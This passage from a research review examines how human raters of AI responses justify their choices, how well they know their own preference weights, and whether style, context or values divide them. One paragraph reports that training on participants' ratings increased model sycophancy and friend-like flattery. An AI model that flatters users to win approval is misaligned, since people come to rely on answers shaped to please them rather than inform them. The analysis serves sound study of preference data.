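Suppose a participant chose the longest answer because it seemed the most informative. If she gave that as her reason, she would describe her impression accurately but leave out that the answer's length helped create it.

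### Justifications written under guidelines

Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference explained their choices in about 100 words on average. Wang and colleagues took one justification for each of 6,618 pairs of responses and used a language model to identify the topics discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of the justifications, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%.

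Wang and colleagues also checked the justifications for the attributes on Sharma and colleagues' list. Attributes close to those in the HelpSteer guidelines appeared in 90.1% of justifications, stylistic ones in 5.9% and sycophantic ones in 1.4%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines focused raters on substance.

The grouping of the attributes accounts for part of the contrast. The group close to the guidelines includes being well written, well structured and concise, which many people would call style. The "stylistic" group mainly covers manner, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive. Most of the 1.4% in the sycophantic group comes from responses that matched the *writing style* of the prompt. Raters mentioned agreement with the user's stated views in only 0.3% of justifications, and with implied views in 0.03%.

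The figures also depend heavily on the counting method. The share that discussed correctness was 61.4% when Wang and colleagues asked a language model, but 12.9% when they searched for words such as "accurate" and "wrong". The search covered only common words, so it missed a lot, but nobody checked the language model's figure against human coders.

More importantly, these raters knew from their guidelines which reasons counted as good, and the contractor could discard their work. A rater who liked an answer because it was friendly had a strong incentive to write about its accuracy instead. The guidelines also told raters to prefer a response that pushes back on a false premise, so "it agreed with the user" would have been a poor justification. The 1.4% is therefore weak evidence that agreement had no influence on their choices.

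Obedience to guidelines can't be the whole explanation, though. When Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants to describe in their own words how an AI should behave, factuality was among the main themes, and those participants had no guidelines. People seem to already believe that a good answer is factual. Guidelines may strengthen that belief, and they may also change which answers raters choose, in which case the raters' justifications would be honest. One could test this by collecting choices and reasons from similar raters with and without the guidelines.

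Wang and colleagues also tested whether the raters' justifications help a model judge responses. They trained one version to write a justification along with its verdict, and another to give only the verdict. The verdict-only version did better on RewardBench, scoring 90.0 against 88.1. Learning to write a hundred words may distract a model from learning which response is better, so this result doesn't show that the raters' reasons were false.

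### Reasons constructed after the choice

Movva and colleagues compared raters' explanations of their choices with features found by an autoencoder that hadn't seen those explanations. For 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a language model checked whether the rater's explanation matched any of the four features active in that pair. It did in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% when the model checked four randomly chosen inactive features instead.

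The gap shows that many explanations refer to real differences between the responses. The 33.3% also shows how easily a vague explanation can match something. If a third of explanations would match any four features, roughly 40% matched for reasons other than chance.

But a match doesn't show that the difference influenced the rater. A rater could choose on a whim, then notice that the winner has practical tips and write that she liked them, and her explanation would count as a match.

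Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that people can do something very similar. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and explained some of their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the response they had *rejected* and labeled it as the one they had selected. Participants raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swaps.

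For example, one participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other one in its place, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and praised it for its "specific and accurate information". Justifications for swapped responses were about as long as ordinary ones and took about as much time to write, so a developer couldn't have used length or writing time to pick them out.

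The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the response was not the one they had chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Some explanations fitted the original choice better than the response on the screen. The page also showed only one response, so participants had to remember the other. Many may have had no strong preference to remember, since their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

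Wu's experiment shows that people can write a fluent, specific explanation for a choice they never made, so such an explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice. An explanation for a choice the rater never made could also pass Movva and colleagues' test, because it describes real features of the response on the screen. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary explanations are invented, because ordinary raters explain choices they really made.

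### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have argued about such reports for decades. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people often can't say what influenced their judgments. They proposed that people explain a judgment using a theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing its causes. In their best-known example, which Wu summarises, people comparing four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

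On this account, reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Correctness is a plausible reason for preferring an answer, so raters will mention it whether or not it influenced them. Few raters would think to say they chose a response because it came second, although HelpSteer2's raters chose the second response somewhat more often. Raters notice length easily but may not think of it as a reason unless an answer is annoyingly long or short, which would explain why their complaints about length were informative.

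The stocking study may not justify distrusting self-reports in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

Newer experiments are more favourable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

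About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own weights better than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just inferring their tastes from their behaviour.

This is good evidence that people have some idea of what they value. But Morris and colleagues listed the attributes for their participants, much as Hoffman's judges received numbers on a sheet, so nobody had to work out the size of a kitchen from the text. A rater of AI responses may know exactly how much she values correctness without knowing what made an answer seem correct. Morris's participants also reported their weights right after making 100 similar choices, while PRISM's participants set their sliders before they had rated anything.

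## Where raters differ: style, context or values

An average weight can hide large differences between people. If half of all raters like bullet lists and the other half dislike them just as much, lists get an average weight of zero, the same as if nobody cared. It also matters what raters disagree about, because a developer can give some users lists and others paragraphs without much risk, but a model that adapts its politics to each user may only confirm what people already think.

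### Pairs that split the raters

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement by reading pairs on which raters had split. They used two datasets. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four raters judged each pair and said whether the better response was significantly or only slightly better. For HelpSteer2, they included the disputed pairs that Nvidia left out of its release, and inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the two helpfulness scores. They counted a pair as diverging when raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

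They sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Only one response refuses | 5% | 4% |
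| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

A pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The last four rows seem to count the same refusals twice, once by form and once by reason.

Three of the authors labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test the categories. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. A related measure that gives credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 and 0.62. Another team might therefore get somewhat different percentages. The samples were also small, so a figure of 38% would have a margin of error of about eight points even if the table included all 150 pairs that the authors read from each dataset.

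Length was the most common cause of disagreement. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Even raters with identical tastes can disagree when a prompt is underspecified, because each has to guess what the user wanted. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database), one response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

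Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than from raters' mistakes. The amount of disagreement doesn't establish this. If all raters had the same tastes but each picked the wrong response one time in ten, four raters would split on 34% of pairs and three raters on 27%. These rates are close to the published ones, although the comparison is rough because the published rates leave out mild disagreements. It is harder to attribute to mistakes the pairs in which some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, which make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

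The labels have a similar weakness, because most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length. A coder looking for the reason behind a disagreement can therefore often point to length, even if the real reason was a careless click. The labels cover only pairs on which raters disagreed. If length also differed noticeably in 40% of the pairs on which raters agreed, the first row of the table would be weak evidence of what divides people.

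The list of causes also has no category for values, and the closest one is refusals. One MultiPref user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and only one of the two responses accepted that any exist. Another user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other said flatly that they are not privileged. Raters who split over these answers may differ in their politics, or only in how bluntly they want a model to correct a false premise.

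Reward models tend to hide disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, which use a five-point scale. The model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on which was better, and still differed by 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

### Weights for individual raters

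A single vote per person can't distinguish a stable taste from a slip, but many votes per person can. Community Alignment records who made each choice, and Movva and colleagues used this to fit a random-slope model. Instead of one weight for everybody, the model gives each rater r a weight of their own for an attribute and assumes that these weights follow a normal distribution:

wᵣ ~ N(w, τ²)

Here w is the average weight, and τ is the standard deviation of the weights across raters. Movva and colleagues ran a separate regression for each rater. They then pooled the results with a method that accounts for the imprecision of each estimate, so that chance differences between raters don't count as real. Separate halves of the rater pool gave similar rankings of which attributes vary most.

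The table shows the five attributes that varied most and two that varied least. The last column, calculated from the normal distribution, gives the share of raters whose weight has the opposite sign to the average.

| Attribute | Average weight | Standard deviation across raters | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts texts in loose prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
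| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasises environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Avoids the subject of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |
| Emphasises outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The 18% in the first row is Movva and colleagues' own estimate of how many raters prefer paragraphs. In a normal distribution, 18% of values lie more than 0.915 standard deviations above the mean, so for 18% of the weights to be positive, their average must be about 0.38 below zero (0.915 × 0.42). This matches the published average of −0.37, apart from rounding.

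Increasing the paragraph attribute by one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds of winning by 0.69 for the average rater and by 0.45 for a rater whose preference for paragraphs is one standard deviation below average. A rater one standard deviation above average is almost indifferent, at 1.05. Raters therefore mostly divide into those who strongly prefer lists and those who hardly mind, with a minority who prefer paragraphs.

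The spread of the weights is a better guide to disagreement than the share of dissenters, as the last two rows show. Raters split almost evenly over whether mentioning food is good or bad, but hardly any of them care much about it.

Movva and colleagues then tested whether knowing how much a rater prefers paragraphs to lists helps predict her choices. They estimated the average weights from people with few annotations. For each of the other raters, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using between 1 and 16 of that rater's conversations, and predicted her remaining choices. The AUC rose by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations. Only 16% of the pairs differ in this attribute, so even knowing a rater's preference exactly would leave most predictions unchanged. The AUC rose faster when they used the conversations with the sharpest contrast between paragraphs and lists.

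They chose formatting because adapting it is much less risky than adapting political content. Being able to make this choice is an advantage of named attributes, since a method that learns a rater's tastes as unlabelled numbers can't leave out the political tastes.

### Stable differences that six conversations can't reveal

PRISM's participants held about six conversations each, which gives far less data per person. Chen and colleagues fitted a random-slope model to their ratings, in which each weight could vary between participants, and added variation between conversations held by the same participant. Variation between participants is a stable difference between people, while variation between one person's conversations reflects the topic, the occasion or the person's mood.

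After correction for multiple tests, the weights on five of the twelve text features differed stably between participants. The weight on length varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23 (in units of each participant's own spread of ratings). If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers, other things equal. Refusal language had the next largest standard deviation, 0.12. The figure for lists and headings was only 0.08, perhaps because answers of about 57 words rarely need them.

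For most features, a person's weight varied across conversations at least as much as average weights varied across people. Some of this variation depended on the request. The weight on length, normally 5.56 rating points, was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics and rose with the length of the prompt. Refusals lowered an answer's rating less when the topic was controversial. But these shifts don't explain the stable differences between people. When Chen and colleagues allowed for them, the spread of the length weight between participants stayed at 0.17.

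If people differ stably, a weight estimated from half of someone's conversations should resemble the weight estimated from the other half. The correlation between halves averaged only 0.021, but this is consistent with stable differences. When Chen and colleagues simulated ratings with stable differences of the size they had estimated, the two halves correlated at between 0.006 and 0.044. Each half had only about three conversations, so chance variation was much larger than the real differences.

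Given the simulated correlation of 0.044 for length, the standard formula for lengthening a test suggests that a participant would need to hold roughly 65 conversations before half of the variation in estimated weights reflected real differences between people. Community Alignment's most active raters made hundreds of choices, which helps explain why individual tastes were easier to find there.

The evidence for stable differences in PRISM also depends on the model's assumptions. A second method with weaker assumptions gave a range for the variation in length weights that was wide enough to include zero.

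Personal information barely helped predict how participants would rank new answers. Adding either participants' comments or their record of liking particular AI models raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any personal information. Adding each participant's own estimated weights lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding demographics and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55. Replacing the underlying prediction model, which treats everyone alike, with a more flexible shared model raised accuracy by 1.11 points. A developer with this much data per person would do better to improve the shared model first.

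### Training a model for each person

*PRISM-X* tested personalisation with live conversations instead of recorded ones. Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on PRISM's ratings. The pooled version learned from everyone's ratings. The personal version also learned a short set of numbers for each participant, which is placed before the prompt to steer the response. The 530 returning participants then compared both versions with the original model and with a model whose instructions described the participant.

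| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the untrained model (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Untrained | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal instructions | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on the pooled data. Knowing the individual added 1.46 points, and its effect on first choices was borderline statistically significant. The model with personal instructions scored low mostly because its responses were shorter.

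The small gain from personalization could mean that people want much the same things or, as the PRISM analysis suggests, that ratings from six conversations are too few to learn from. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personal. If people keep asking about the same subjects in the same style, the model can learn what people who write such prompts tend to like.

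A change in participants' preferences over the two years is a less likely explanation. When participants saw the description of an ideal AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may be reluctant to disagree with their own words, but fewer than half edited the text when given the chance, and the edits were mostly small.

Not all of the participants' shared preferences were desirable. A language model graded the responses on four traits from 1 to 10. For responses of equal length, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for acting like a friend. Training on the participants' ratings increased all three traits. These are associations, but they suggest that a pooled model partly learns a shared liking for flattery.

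### Age, politics and communities

If values divide raters, people with different backgrounds or beliefs should weight some attributes differently. Movva and colleagues tested this in the Community Alignment dataset. The weight raters gave to paragraphs varied with age, education and gender, but not detectably with politics. The five attributes whose weights did vary with politics all concern content: sustainability, cultural or spiritual reflections, community ties, technology and food.

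This is the best sign in these data that values matter, but the published tests show only that the groups differ, not by how much. Food was one of the attributes on which individual raters varied least, so a political difference over food can't be large. The tests also treat each choice as independent, although many choices came from the same people. A few prolific raters with unusual tastes could therefore make two groups look more different than they are.

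In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) compared groups of participants within PRISM. They used Perspective, the classifier that mislabelled comments about race in the study of news sites, to score responses for qualities such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity (asking questions to understand the other person). Well-reasoned, nuanced responses got the highest ratings overall. Participants under 45 rated toxic responses and personal stories lower than older participants did. Participants who thought AI should reflect their values gave less weight to reasoning and nuance, and more to curiosity. Participants gave similar weight to compassion, respect and shared outlook across gender, age, ethnicity and views about AI.

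A difference in taste for length, as well as in values, may partly explain why people who want AI to reflect their values put less weight on reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that participants who cared more about AI reflecting their values also rewarded length less. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not include length in their regressions. A mild dislike of long answers could therefore show up as a lower weight on reasoning, because longer answers have more room for reasons and qualifications.

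Participants whose prompts were more toxic also rated toxic responses higher. This may reflect a stable difference between raters, if these participants enjoy hostility, or a temporary one, if they were having a hostile conversation and wanted a hostile reply.

Reddit's communities differ more from one another, though their members vote on comments by people rather than AI responses. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) predicted which of two comments got more net upvotes in 45 communities. They used nine attributes of style, such as formality, humour and directness, and ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and achievement. To train a detector for each attribute, they had a large language model rewrite comments with more or less of that attribute but the same meaning. The prediction model then learned how much weight to give each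 attribute in each community.

| Attributes in the model | Average accuracy | r/humor | r/Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 87.3% | 74.5% |
| Style only | 84.5% | 91.8% | 75.4% |
| Values only | 84.4% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| Both | 84.9% | 91.4% | 75.4% |

On average, values improved the predictions about as much as style did, and the 0.1-point difference is well within the margin of error. Both gains are small because the model without attributes already took the comments as input and could learn each community's habits. Preferences differed between communities in plausible ways, with the history forum r/AskHistorians favouring long answers and a support group for people with narcissistic parents favouring supportive ones.

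These results don't show clearly whether values divide people. The same person may upvote both a long answer about the Roman army and a one-line joke, so differences between communities may reflect context as well as who belongs to them. The value labels may also capture style. "Stimulation", which in Schwartz's theory means a desire for novelty and excitement, was among the most important attributes in communities as different as r/humor and r/confession, so the detector may simply be measuring how lively the writing is.

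### Raters who see the same differences and choose differently

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate differences in how judges perceive attributes from differences in how they weight them. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge picked the better response in a pair and, in separate questions, the response with more of each of 87 attributes.

Nineteen of the judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and every judge with a consistent opinion about insight found the first more insightful. The judges evidently perceived the plans similarly but disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more.

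When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures exclude two judges that were strongly biased by the order of the responses. They also exclude comparisons in which a judge changed its answer when the order changed. Excluding these comparisons raises the agreement because it removes the most doubtful perceptions.

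A small study with people gave a similar result. Seven raters judged 21 pairs on which the LLM judges had disagreed, answering questions about two or three attributes per pair. On average, two raters agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time, little more than chance, but they agreed on the attributes 92.8% of the time. Cao and colleagues selected both the pairs and the attributes, and people easily agree on obvious contrasts, so the 92.8% won't hold for responses in general. The study does show that people can describe two responses the same way and still prefer different ones.

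Correctness is an exception. When LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful. This result and the experiments in which people overlooked errors suggest that raters who disagree about facts often differ in what they notice, whereas those who disagree about style mostly differ in how much weight they give each attribute. Better information could therefore settle many disagreements about facts but few about style.

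The judges' weights were also far more repeatable than those of PRISM's participants. Each judge's weights had a reliability above 0.9, after a correction for estimating them from half the data at a time. Each judge had given tens of thousands of verdicts, so the difference mainly reflects the amount of data.

### Does style really divide raters most?

Length and format rank highest in the hand-coded disagreements and in both sets of individual weights. For several reasons, this may not mean that people differ more over style than over values.

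Many prompts don't involve raters' values. For example, a rater's views on abortion won't affect how she judges a recipe. This objection is weaker for PRISM, where 61% of the conversations concerned the participant's values or a controversial topic. But none of the twelve features in Chen and colleagues' analysis measures what position an answer takes. The closest is the answer's similarity to the participant's description of herself, which is a crude measure of whether she agrees with the answer.

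To reveal differences in raters' values, responses must also differ in the values they express. In PRISM, they differ mainly in tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's responses vary more in content, and three of its five most divisive attributes concern what a response talks about. These three aren't pure measures of values, since people who agree about the environment can still differ in their patience with digressions about sustainability.

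The ranking also depends on how much the responses vary in each attribute, because Movva and colleagues use standardised weights. If the emphasis on sustainability had varied twice as much between responses, and the same raters had held the same views, the standard deviation of its weight across raters would have doubled from 0.22 to 0.44, slightly more than the 0.42 for paragraphs. The finding that format divides raters most therefore depends partly on what the language model happened to write.

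Some ratings may not express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. They distinguish these "non-attitudes" from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

A search of PRISM found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same participant had rated nearly identical material. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant wrote "Hello" three times, got the same greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

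In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the response and the model were the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. This doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes, because the 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings. The classification also relied on the content being rated, so an erratic rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. The finding that non-attitudes cluster on trivial content therefore follows from the definition.

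Some of the changes may arise simply because raters judge an answer against the others shown beside it, which could differ from one occasion to the next. A rater might reasonably give a plain greeting 100 next to three garbled replies and 50 next to three warmer ones. Comparing answers only within a conversation, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem.

Participants' preferences were inconsistent even when they judged the same material in the same sitting. *PRISM-X* asked them to both rate and rank four models after each set of conversations, and they ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time. Given a participant's profile and the transcripts, GPT-4o predicted the participant's first choice 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because participants were themselves inconsistent, a fair benchmark for such predictions is closer to 69% than to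 100%.

Inconsistency can also shift the average rating. In PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes judgments of harm more lenient. The causation could partly run the other way, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, removing inconsistent raters would exclude some people who make finer distinctions.

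Repeating questions doesn't reveal whether raters interpret the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, and a random-slope model will show a stable difference in their weights. But they may want the same things from an AI. If they differ only in how they read the instructions, clearer instructions would remove the disagreement and personalisation would be a mistake.

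Inconsistent judgments probably make disagreements over values look smaller than they are. Among the inconsistent PRISM ratings, those of value-laden content mostly reflected constructed preferences, in which raters focused on different considerations on different occasions. Inconsistency shrinks a person's estimated weights, which also shrinks the measured differences between people. A rater who leans towards tradition, but whose judgment depends on which side of a question she thinks of first, may look almost indifferent, while one who always prefers lists will stand out after a few dozen choices.
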